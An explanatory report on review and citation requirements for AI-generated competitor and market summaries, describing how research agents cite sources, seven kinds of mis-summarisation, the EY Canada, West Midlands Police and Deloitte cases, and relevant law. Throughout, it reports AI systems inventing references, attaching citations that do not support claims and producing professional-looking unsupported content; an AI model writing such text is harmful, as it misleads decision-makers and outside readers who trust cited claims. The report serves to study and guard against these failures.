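# Human review and citation requirements for AI-generated competitor and market summaries

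## What AI summaries are and how they misstate their sources

An AI summary of a competitor or market is a text that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text) writes from other documents, such as company filings, news reports, analysts' notes, price lists or the organisation's own files. It can be a paragraph above search results or a report of many pages. Many of the questions people ask such tools are about business. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 150,000 real queries to Alibaba's Qwen DeepResearch by subject, and economy and business made up 17.2%, second only to science and technology.

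Many organisations require a named person to approve an AI-generated summary, and every claim in it to carry a reference that a reader can follow, before anyone acts on the summary or shares it outside the organisation. A claim here means a single statement that a reader can check against a source. Both requirements address mis-summarisation. A summary can read well and still mislead readers about its sources by adding to them, altering them, overstating them or leaving things out.

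### From question to cited report

In the simplest setup, someone types a question, such as how a rival's prices have changed this year. Software searches a collection of documents for the passages most similar to the question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation. Older summarising software copied whole sentences from the source, which read badly but left little room for factual error. Language models write new sentences, which *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes as more coherent but open to factual errors that copying would have avoided.

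A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources and writes a cited report. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) recommends its own version for subjects where the relevant information is scattered. Fan and colleagues divide the process into three stages: the system clarifies the question, investigates, then synthesises what it found. According to OpenAI, the user describes the outcome they want and chooses which websites, files and connected apps the system may use. The system then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can interrupt the system while it runs, and at the end receives a report with citations or links "so you can verify the information". The user therefore has to check the claims, and there can be many of them. In 100 test reports from each system, Fan and colleagues counted an average of about 109 claim-source pairs per report for OpenAI, 117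 for Qwen and 25 for Perplexity, whose reports were much shorter.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the research feature of the company's Claude models. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents that search in parallel. Each subagent condenses what it finds and returns it to the lead agent, which combines the results and decides whether to search further. Once the report is written, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to determine where the citations belong.

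In that design, the system writes the prose first and adds references afterwards. Other systems write both in one pass. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches using mostly one small Llama model and found a trade-off. On a set of short factual statements, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but found only 27% of the references it should have, while citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and found 74% of the references. Better models have appeared since, so the direction of the trade-off is more useful than the numbers. The paper recommends citing afterwards for most high-stakes work. Reviewers of such work may therefore see a reference that is not the source of the sentence, only a document that looked like a good match.

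When a system searches for evidence is a separate choice from when it adds citations. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of the methods that rely on outside evidence retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% retrieve it after a draft exists. In another 20%, the evidence comes with the request, as when someone uploads a filing and asks for a summary.

AI systems that pass text between components can lose information at each step, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares to a game of telephone. In the three open-source systems the paper covers, one component compresses the pages a search returns, another turns the compressed text into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the final report. In one example, an agent wrote that PwC US would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly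 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release supports the $1 billion figure, but the percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article, which the agent did not cite. In a second example, the notes correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator dropped the citation when it paraphrased the note.

The least reliable steps were mostly those that combine documents. In the highest-ranked of the three systems, an automated judge found a mistake in 3.8% of extracts from a single page and in 62% of sentences summarising several pages. Competitor briefs nearly always combine several documents.

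### Seven kinds of mis-summarisation

The examples in this table are all invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented source | A brief cites a consultancy's "Retail Outlook 2026". The consultancy never issued one. |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A 30% market share carries a link to the rival's annual report, which contains no market-share figure. |
| Changed figure or company | Two rivals' profit margins, 14% and 17%, appear the wrong way round. |
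| Overstated finding | A filing mentions that the rival "may consider" entering Poland. In the brief, it will enter Poland. |
| Out-of-date fact | The brief quotes a list price that the rival withdrew eight months ago. |
| Weak source presented as a strong one | An "industry estimate" of market size goes back to a blog post by a company selling into that market. |
| Omission | The brief reports record sales and leaves out the product recall in the same filing. |

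All of these except the last are commission errors, meaning the summary contains wrong or unsupported content. An omission is a material fact or caveat in the sources that the summary leaves out.

Researchers distinguish invented sources from real sources that don't support the claim, as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) does, because the two failures need different tests. Opening the link usually exposes an invented source, but it doesn't expose a real page cited for the wrong claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a study of AI agents on biomedical questions, argues that the second failure is more consequential because readers are more inclined to trust a working link. This argument is based on reasoning about readers rather than measured harm, but it doesn't depend on the subject being medicine. It also fits the results in *Cited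 but Not Verified* (2026), where 14 models consistently produced working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three things tested.

Changed figures and companies are characteristic errors in summaries of financial text. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at the bank BNY, defines ten categories of misstatement. The team used a model to generate fictional finance documents designed to provoke each one. Documents meant to make a summary swap one company for another name at least three similar firms close together and interleave their figures. Others put a "not" in a subordinate clause or tell events out of order. One category covers merged claims, such as when a source says a bank is expanding its equities desk in London and opening a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt, and the summary says it is doing both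 in both cities. Because the documents were designed to cause errors, they show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does with ordinary filings.

Two benchmarks built on financial documents describe similar errors. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) lists cases where models found the right table but read the wrong row, or found the right company but missed the period. *Fin-RATE* (2026), which uses company filings to the US securities regulator, also lists wrong fiscal years, confused units and misidentified metrics. A quick look at the citation will not catch these errors, because the cited page does contain the table, with a number much like the one in the brief.

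A summary overstates its source when it changes the words that qualify a fact. Pawar and colleagues distinguish two forms of overstatement. In the first, the summary drops a hedge, so "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". In the second, it broadens a narrow claim. For example, the source reports that digital advice tools gained 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter, and the summary reports a 12% rise with no region, client group or date. They also list invented causes, where the source mentions two events together and the summary presents one as the result of the other.

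It is less clear how common the subtle forms are compared with plain fabrication. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scored citations on a five-level scale that allowed for subtle distortions, such as a dropped qualifier. Most citations scored as either fully supported or fully fabricated, the two ends of the scale. However, a small language model did the scoring, and it may have made coarser distinctions than a careful human reader would, although it agreed well with human annotators on a sample.

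An out-of-date fact or a weak source can pass a comparison with the cited page, because the summary reproduces the page faithfully and the fault lies in the choice of page. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) make this objection to citation checking in general in *DeepFact*, arguing that a source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Seo and colleagues measured faithfulness and suitability separately and found that the models that stuck closest to their sources tended to choose less suitable ones, while those that chose more suitable sources tended to follow them less closely.

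AI research tools have often chosen poor sources. In early 2025 the research company FutureSearch found that OpenAI's new research agent often chose company blogs and spam sites over authoritative sources. Anthropic's testers saw its early agents choose "content farms", pages written to rank well in search engines, and the company says that adding rules about source quality to the prompts helped. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) describes both Google's and OpenAI's tools citing Facebook and Reddit, and relying on survey papers when they should have cited the original work. Vendors have had time to improve their tools since then, but company websites still made up about 21% of citations for each of the ten models that Seo and colleagues tested in 2026. In competitor research, a rival's own site is the best source for its current prices but a poor one for its standing in the market.

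Omissions are harder to see than any of these, because there is no sentence to check. Schott and colleagues asked a model to summarise the top five results of ten searches and to mention every result. Their raters twice noted a summary with results missing, which they could spot only because they knew what should have been there. A manager reading a finished market brief has no list of results to compare it with. FutureSearch called incomplete research that appears comprehensive "particularly dangerous", which seems right.

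Over-reliance is a reader's error: accepting AI output that is wrong, often because nobody checked it. Reviewing earlier studies of AI search tools, Schott and colleagues report that users visit fewer primary sources and frequently leave fluent answers unverified, although fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examined about 1,000 agent-written reports and found that over 39% of the failures occurred in the writing stage, prominently through unsupported but professional-looking content.

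### What a citation and a signature can do

A traceable citation points the reader to the exact passage said to support a claim, not just to the front page of a 200-page filing. If a summary says Northern Europe is a rival's fastest-growing region, a reviewer with a traceable citation can read the cited paragraph and decide whether it supports that sentence, without having to research the claim independently.

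A citation only makes it possible to check a claim. Someone still has to open the page to see whether the source supports it, because supported and unsupported claims look the same when both have citations. Even then, the check does not establish whether the source is reliable or what else the brief should have included.

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a specific version for a specific use. It makes that person accountable to the organisation for the text. It also adds judgement that source links can't provide, since a person who knows the market may notice that a price looks stale or that a major competitor is missing. But the record shows only that someone approved the text, not that they opened any of its sources. *VeriTrace* (2026), written by the developers of a research agent, says that the agent's outputs remain drafts which people should check before use in finance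 and other high-stakes settings. Approving a draft without checking it does not correct its errors.

The two requirements therefore depend on each other. Without citations, the person signing must either redo the research or trust the text, and if no one is responsible for reviewing the summary, the citations may go unopened.

### Strategic use, external-facing use and the Northfield brief

A use is strategic when the summary informs a decision that commits the organisation, such as an acquisition, a price change or entry into a new market. It is external-facing when the summary or claims from it reach people outside the organisation, such as in a published report, a sales comparison or a statement to investors. Errors in strategic use do harm by leading to bad decisions, but colleagues can still question the summary before they decide. Outside readers usually can't question it, and they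 attribute its claims to the organisation.

One document can serve both purposes. Suppose a company asks a deep research agent for a one-page brief on a rival called Northfield. The strategy team wants it for a board paper on pricing, and the sales team wants it for a sheet comparing the two companies' products. The brief contains 20 claims that need a source. It cites Northfield's announcement for the claim that Northfield has cut its price, but omits that the announcement limits the cut to new customers.

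Pawar and colleagues would probably classify this mistake as over-generalisation, since the brief turns a narrow claim into a broad one. This report treats it as an omission because Northfield did cut its price, and the brief misleads by leaving out the limit on that cut. The difference matters in review because a reviewer who only checks the announcement for a price cut will miss the limit, which they would find by looking for conditions missing from the brief.

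The same gap would cause different problems in the board paper and the sales sheet. The board might lower prices for every customer to match a cut that most of Northfield's customers never received. The sales sheet would give buyers a false comparison, and an existing Northfield customer thinking of switching would see a Northfield price lower than the one on their own invoice. Each document needs its own sign-off, because a sign-off covers one version for one use.

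## Failures in published reports and official decisions

The Northfield brief is invented, but real organisations have published or acted on text with the same kinds of fault. The public record is detailed enough to trace the errors from origin to discovery in two cases, a market report by the consulting firm EY and a police assessment of the risk from visiting football fans. The police assessment is not business research, so its lessons should be applied with some care. It resembles a competitor brief in that staff collected claims about an outside group from several sources and passed them up to people who had to make a decision.

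### EY Canada's report on loyalty programmes

In late 2025 EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud against loyalty schemes such as airline miles and store points. It credited two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and invented references, made the report's faults widely known with its investigation *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) dates the investigation to 14 May 2026 and reports that it found 16 of the 27 references to be hallucinated, or made up by a language model.

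EY listed its sources, with links, in a table at the back of the report. GPTZero describes eight of the entries individually, and five of those had dead links. The other three links opened real pages that could not support any claim: Gartner's main site, McKinsey's home page and a TechCrunch page of articles on loyalty programmes. A dead link doesn't prove that a source never existed, since websites delete pages, and GPTZero accepts that this may have happened with one of the five. But deletion is a poor explanation for so many dead links in a report only a few months old.

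The worst error for anyone sizing the market is that the report uses the same US$200 billion figure for two different things. In the executive summary, it is the value of all loyalty points worldwide, of which 30–50%, or $60–100 billion, go unused. On page 10, it is the value of the unused points alone. If 30–50% of points go unused, the page 10 figure would make the whole market worth between $400 billion and about $670 billion, two to three times the value in the summary.

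One version of the figure cited Forbes and the other cited McKinsey, but GPTZero could find neither source. A real Forbes article from 2020 does use the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy", so the first version may have come from a real source that the reference failed to identify. For the second version, an obscure British fintech magazine called *Financial IT* had run a similar blog post six months before EY published. The post put the value of idle points at over $200 billion, in nearly the same words as EY's, and cited a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)". McKinsey never produced such a report, but the same title appears in EY's table. Copying seems far more likely than two separate inventions of one title, although it is unclear from the match whether a person or an AI tool did the copying.

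Some figures had real sources but were still misleading. EY's report stated that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, and credited this figure to a payment processor on one page and a fraud-prevention company on another. The original source seems to be a 2017 Ipsos survey. The report also stated on page 6 that attacks had risen 89% since 2019, but on page 11 that this rise took place between 2018 and 2019. A real index partly supports the page 11 version. The page 6 version presents an old one-year change as a trend that continues to the present.

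Others had already used the report by the time EY removed it. The *Canberra Times* referred to it in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried, and GPTZero found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity giving answers based on its false content. Information Age quotes EY Canada as saying that it was reviewing how the report came to be published, takes the accuracy of its content seriously and is committed to using AI responsibly.

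GPTZero gains customers from stories like this one. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* says the story came from a communications firm working for GPTZero, in a message whose subject line announced that AI had written 72% of the report (a figure unrelated to the 72% of loyalty programmes). That percentage deserves less weight than the count of false references because it is a detector's estimate, and critics have often faulted AI detectors for false positives (Fortune, 2026). GPTZero's Edward Tian told Fortune that checking whether a cited paper exists is a different problem. The company puts its citation tool's accuracy at over 99%. This is its own figure, but that matters little here because a GPTZero employee also checked the results by hand, and anyone with the report could have followed the same links.

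### The West Midlands Police assessment

Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a Safety Advisory Group, a panel of local bodies that advises on safety at sports grounds. On 16 October the group decided that no Maccabi fans should attend. West Midlands Police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

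A week after the decision, the police set out their evidence in a report, which stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham. That match never took place. Craig Guildford (2026), then chief constable, traced the claim in a letter to MPs. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK. He or she emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for the tactical plan, who noted them in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager repeated the claim at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets strategy, and five weeks later it appeared in the report.

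The claim therefore went uncorrected for seven weeks and passed through an email, a plan and a meeting, although checking West Ham's past fixtures would have disproved it. Hirsch and colleagues described sources getting lost when AI components pass text to one another, and in Birmingham the same thing happened between people.

The evidence does not show that the claim passed the force's checks. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), who oversees inspections of police forces as chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the material in the force's report had never gone through its dedicated intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation had no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force nevertheless approved it.

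The invented match did not cause the ban, which the advisory group decided on 16 October after spoken briefings. According to Cooke, the briefing that day contained none of the errors he identified. The written report came later, for a meeting on 24 October at which the group was to reconsider the question. But AI-generated material had entered the process before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that a letter of 10 October from the gold commander to the group's chair included questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. Cooke points out that these claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

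Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report:

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Over 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
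| 500–600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and some damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
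| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

An interviewee from the force told the inspectors that the first of these was "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, but its report doesn't give an origin for every line, and at least one error seems to have been a person's. The force's records of the briefing from the Dutch police gave a figure of about 2,000 officers, but the force's report said 5,000, which Guildford later described as a "professional assumption".

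Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, had influenced both the content and the strength of the police's advice. The Home Affairs Committee agreed. The pattern of errors supports this conclusion. Apart from the invented match, every error in the table exaggerates the disorder or the Maccabi fans' part in it, whereas carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. The force also had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims, including the one about the river.

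The same bias affected what the police left out or played down. In early September they had received intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet the Home Affairs Committee judged that the evidence they gave the advisory group concentrated on the danger from the visiting fans. The police also failed to consult representatives of the local Jewish community before making their recommendation, which made them less likely to hear anything that challenged their view. A strategy team that has already made up its mind about a competitor could make the same mistake by accepting any supporting claim, whether from Copilot or another source.

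The advisory group could have acted as a second check. Its chair wrote on 9 October to ask for a clearer rationale, and the reply was the gold commander's letter, which contained inaccurate claims. The group needed the underlying evidence but received more assertions. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police on events that were a matter of public record. Cooke puts more of the responsibility on the police, who sent an unusually large number of senior officers to the meetings and argued so forcefully that members had little option but to agree. Both criticisms seem fair, and reviewers who know less about a subject than the author commonly have difficulty challenging the author's account. Parts of the police account were publicly questioned in November, after *The Sunday Times* obtained the written report and asked the Dutch police about it.

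Guildford twice gave MPs a wrong explanation for the invented match. On 1 December he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the error came from Google. He corrected this in writing on 12 January. By his own account, he had learned of the Copilot search three days earlier. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. But it noted that others in the force knew by 6 January, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out. If the report had recorded a source beside each claim, he could have explained the error correctly on 1 December.

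The chief constable's approval of the police's recommendation did not expose the false claims. *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police* records that the MP Valerie Vaz asked who had reviewed the evidence and signed off the decision. The home secretary replied that the chief constable had made the final decision on the recommendation.

Guildford has since retired, and the force blocked all access to Copilot, LBC reported. In August 2026 the police complaints watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The allegations include that Guildford may have failed to ensure the report was properly scrutinised, and that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

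The inspectorate's final report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), it recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product made with AI. It also calls for new guidance under which members of advisory groups declare their use of AI and always have a person verify what it generates. Both measures are sensible, but they depend on somebody knowing that AI was involved. The intelligence manager's use of Copilot was unauthorised, and senior officers did not at first know about it. A rule that sends only declared AI text to a reviewer would have missed the West Ham match and, if a person made that error, the 5,000 officers as well.

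### Two Deloitte reports for governments

Deloitte had to correct two reports to governments in 2025. The first, for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, reviewed the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model, and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The contract was worth about A$440,000 and Deloitte repaid only the final instalment, though accounts of the case sometimes confuse the two amounts.

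The second was a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid about C$1.6 million for it. *The Independent*, a local news site, found at least four references in the plan to nonexistent research papers, some credited to real researchers. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by the plan's recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of research citations, not to write the plan.

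That defence is weaker than it sounds. If Deloitte could replace the false references without changing any conclusion, either other evidence supported the conclusions or nothing did, and the false references only made them look supported. Consultants can evidently run this risk when they add citations after writing the prose, as some of the AI systems described earlier do.

### Why public cases give no error rate

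Estimating how often reports contain errors like these requires knowing how many reports were checked and how many of those were sound. GPTZero says that it automatically finds and scans public reports from major consulting firms and releases its findings one report at a time. Its account of the EY case doesn't include the number of reports scanned. Even with that number, readers could infer little about the quality of internal review, because errors that reviewers catch never reach the published version and nobody outside the firm learns of them.

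Public cases are also a skewed sample of the errors that get through. Outsiders can obtain almost no competitor briefs, and reference-checking software is best at detecting citations of sources that don't exist. An omission like the one in the Northfield brief would probably go unnoticed. Most known cases therefore involve invented sources, whether or not these are the most common fault. A false citation is also more likely to make the news in an EY report than in a small firm's newsletter.

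A few well-documented cases are enough to show that seniority alone is not a reliable safeguard. EY's report named two partners, and the force's top leadership approved the police report. The cases can't show how many errors senior people do stop.

### Which check would have stopped each error

The answers in this table are judgements about what would probably have happened, since no one can rerun the cases.

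| Error | A rule that claims need citations | Opening the source | An independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY: sources that do not exist | No, the references were there | Yes | Only by trying the links |
| EY: $200 billion with two meanings | No, both versions had a reference | Yes, neither source could be found | Yes, by comparing two pages |
| Police: the West Ham match | Probably, if the rule excluded AI answers as sources | Yes | Yes, with a fixture list |
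| Police: exaggerations about Amsterdam | Partly | Yes, in the official Dutch reports | Yes, by asking the Dutch police |
| Police: local threats played down | No | No | Only one who knew about the threats |
| Deloitte: invented works and papers | No | Yes | Yes, as outsiders later proved |

Requiring citations isn't enough, because false references satisfy the rule. EY's table of sources would have passed any check that references were present. A rule requiring traceable citations would have caught more, since a link to McKinsey's home page would fail it. In the police case, as far as the public record shows, the West Ham claim had no source except Copilot's answer, so a requirement to cite a match record would have sent somebody to look for one.

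Opening the source would have stopped most of these errors with little effort. The exception in the table is the omission of local threats. Opening the cited source can also fail to reveal that a figure is unsupported. If EY had honestly cited the *Financial IT* post instead of the McKinsey report, a reviewer who opened the post would have found the $200 billion figure and might well have approved it. The reviewer would have discovered that the post had no source only by looking for one. For a figure that matters to a decision, the reviewer needs to follow the references back to whoever first produced it.

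Independent reviewers have the most varied record. Rudge knew his field well enough to be suspicious of works he had never heard of, and *The Sunday Times* contacted the people whose words the police were supposedly reporting. The advisory group was also independent of the police, but it had neither advantage and relied on the police for its facts. Academic peer reviewers can miss invented references too. *Fortune* reports that GPTZero found some in papers that had passed review for a leading AI conference. Independence seems to help when the reviewer also has subject knowledge or direct access to the evidence, and the time to use it. Someone with none of these can still catch a contradiction like EY's if they read the whole document.

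## Legal and professional reasons for human sign-off

In most industries, a company can give its board an unsigned, uncited AI summary of a rival without breaking any law. Legal duties mostly begin when the text leaves the organisation. These duties tend to require evidence, reasonable care or a notice that AI produced the text, and few require a signature. Organisations have mostly chosen named sign-off and a citation for every claim as ways to meet them. US brokers and lawyers are exceptions, because their rules hold specific people responsible for specific documents.

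### Published text under the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this to readers if the text is published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article does not require them to cite sources in either case.

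The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but gave publishers of AI text no extra time. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Its only extension under Article 50 gave companies that already had generative AI systems on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the output. Text published before 2 August needs no label, but a draft that AI wrote in July and a company published in September needs one.

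These details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

Whether the duty applies to a market report depends largely on who can read it. The European Commission treats text as published when a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can access it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include economic and financial developments that the public may debate. The table applies this to several kinds of report. The listed company example comes from the Commission, and the other answers are judgements based on its definitions and examples.

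| AI-generated text | Does the duty apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Northfield board paper | No | Internal texts are not published |
| A consultant's market study for one client | Probably not | Only the client can read it |
| The Northfield sales sheet | Probably not | Ordinary advertising is outside the duty, though claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability may not be |
| A market report sold to many subscribers | Depends on the subject | House prices invite public debate; industrial adhesives rarely do |
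| A free public report on loyalty fraud, like EY's | Probably | Fraud that affects consumers is a matter for public debate |
| Investor information on a listed company's website | Yes | The Commission gives this example |

EY's actual report came out in late 2025, before the duty applied.

Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee people in the EU using the text. A company that commissions an advertisement but has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI does not have the duty. By the same reasoning, the consultancy would usually have the duty for a commissioned market report. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

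To qualify for the exemption, content must undergo human review, which the Commission describes as a deliberate examination of the substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content don't qualify. The exemption lapses if AI makes any substantive change after the review, so an organisation relying on it needs to know which version the reviewer saw. The Commission doesn't say how many errors a reviewer has to find.

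Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Either a person or a company can hold it, and the publisher must make the holder's identity and contact details easy to find. A company can therefore meet this condition without naming the employee who checked the report. Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. According to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to having pre-publication review policies and ensuring that somebody holds editorial responsibility.

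### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

An organisation can be liable for a false statement even if no AI law applies to it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not accept claims made after travel, and it refused the refund.

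In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers.

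The decision is also relevant to citations. The chatbot's answer included a link to the airline's bereavement page, which stated the policy correctly. Air Canada relied on this, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company that publishes a false claim about a market could expect a similar response if it argued that readers should have found the error by checking the linked source.

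The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Steve Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and rather superficially analysed. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described it as an incremental development of existing law on automated tools. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, giving the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and leaving out the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal therefore never had to decide how much checking would have counted as reasonable care, which is the most important question for a company with a review process.

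The duty of care in the case came from the relationship between a seller and a customer. A reader of a free market report would probably find it harder to establish such a duty, while a client who paid for the report may also be able to rely on the contract.

### Claims about competitors in advertising

Advertising rules are stricter about evidence. Advertisers must have it before they publish a claim, so finding a source after a rival complains is too late. The US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on substantiation requires advertisers to have "a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". Under rule 3.7 of the CAP Code, the British advertising industry's own code, marketers "must hold documentary evidence" for objective claims before they publish them.

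EU Directive 2006/114 allows comparisons with a named competitor only if, among other things, they objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. In the US, a competitor can sue directly under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false statements in commercial advertising about the advertiser's own goods or another company's.

The Northfield sales sheet would probably break these rules. The company has the announcement as evidence that Northfield cut its price, but the sheet presents the cut to every buyer when only new customers received it. The AI-generated brief would not help, because a summary is poor evidence of anything beyond its own contents. The company needs the announcement itself on file, and a person has to compare it with the impression the sheet gives.

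None of these rules requires a printed citation or a named approver. An advertiser could comply by keeping a folder of evidence that customers never see. Traceable citations in the working draft are a practical way to build that folder, and they make unsupported claims obvious.

### Brokers and their regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves. Its Rule 2210 comes closest to requiring sign-off in the sense used here. With some exceptions, a qualified supervisor (a "registered principal") must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The rule also prohibits omitting a material fact or qualification if the omission would make the communication misleading. This closely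 matches the fault in the Northfield brief.

FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a Bloomberg conference that AI doesn't change firms' supervisory obligations. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* also quotes him as wanting people in each firm "who are accountable and are looking at the results". FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), which has a new chapter on generative AI, describes the regulator's rules as technologically neutral and lists supervision, communications and recordkeeping rules among those that can apply when firms use AI. It also reports that summarising text and extracting information from it is the most common use of generative AI among the firms FINRA oversees.

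Under FINRA Rule 2210, a principal must approve a broker's AI-generated market summary before it goes to a large group of retail clients. If only the firm's own staff will read the summary, the firm has more freedom to decide how to supervise it, but it must still have a reasonably designed system of supervision. FINRA's advice on AI is less strict than the rule. FINRA suggests that firms may want to store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people review outputs, including regular checks for errors and bias.

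### False authorities in court

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in US federal court certifies that its legal and factual contentions are well founded, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge found nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules made lawyers responsible for ensuring that their filings are accurate.

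Courts have since become less willing to accept ignorance as an excuse from lawyers. In February 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief drafted with AI and not properly checked. The court considered ignorance of generative AI's risks no longer an excuse, if it had ever been one.

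Some judges have also required certificates. *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (DeLaCerda, 2024) quotes two examples. A federal judge in Texas required lawyers to certify either that AI drafted none of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. A judge in Pennsylvania required them to disclose any use of AI and certify that they had verified every citation. The second certificate is closer to what a competitor brief needs, because the lawyer vouches for each citation instead of the filing in general.

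False claims in a competitor brief may be more likely to go unnoticed than false citations in a court filing. Courts learn of false citations because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check them. A competitor brief usually has no opposing reader, and the rival it describes may never see it.

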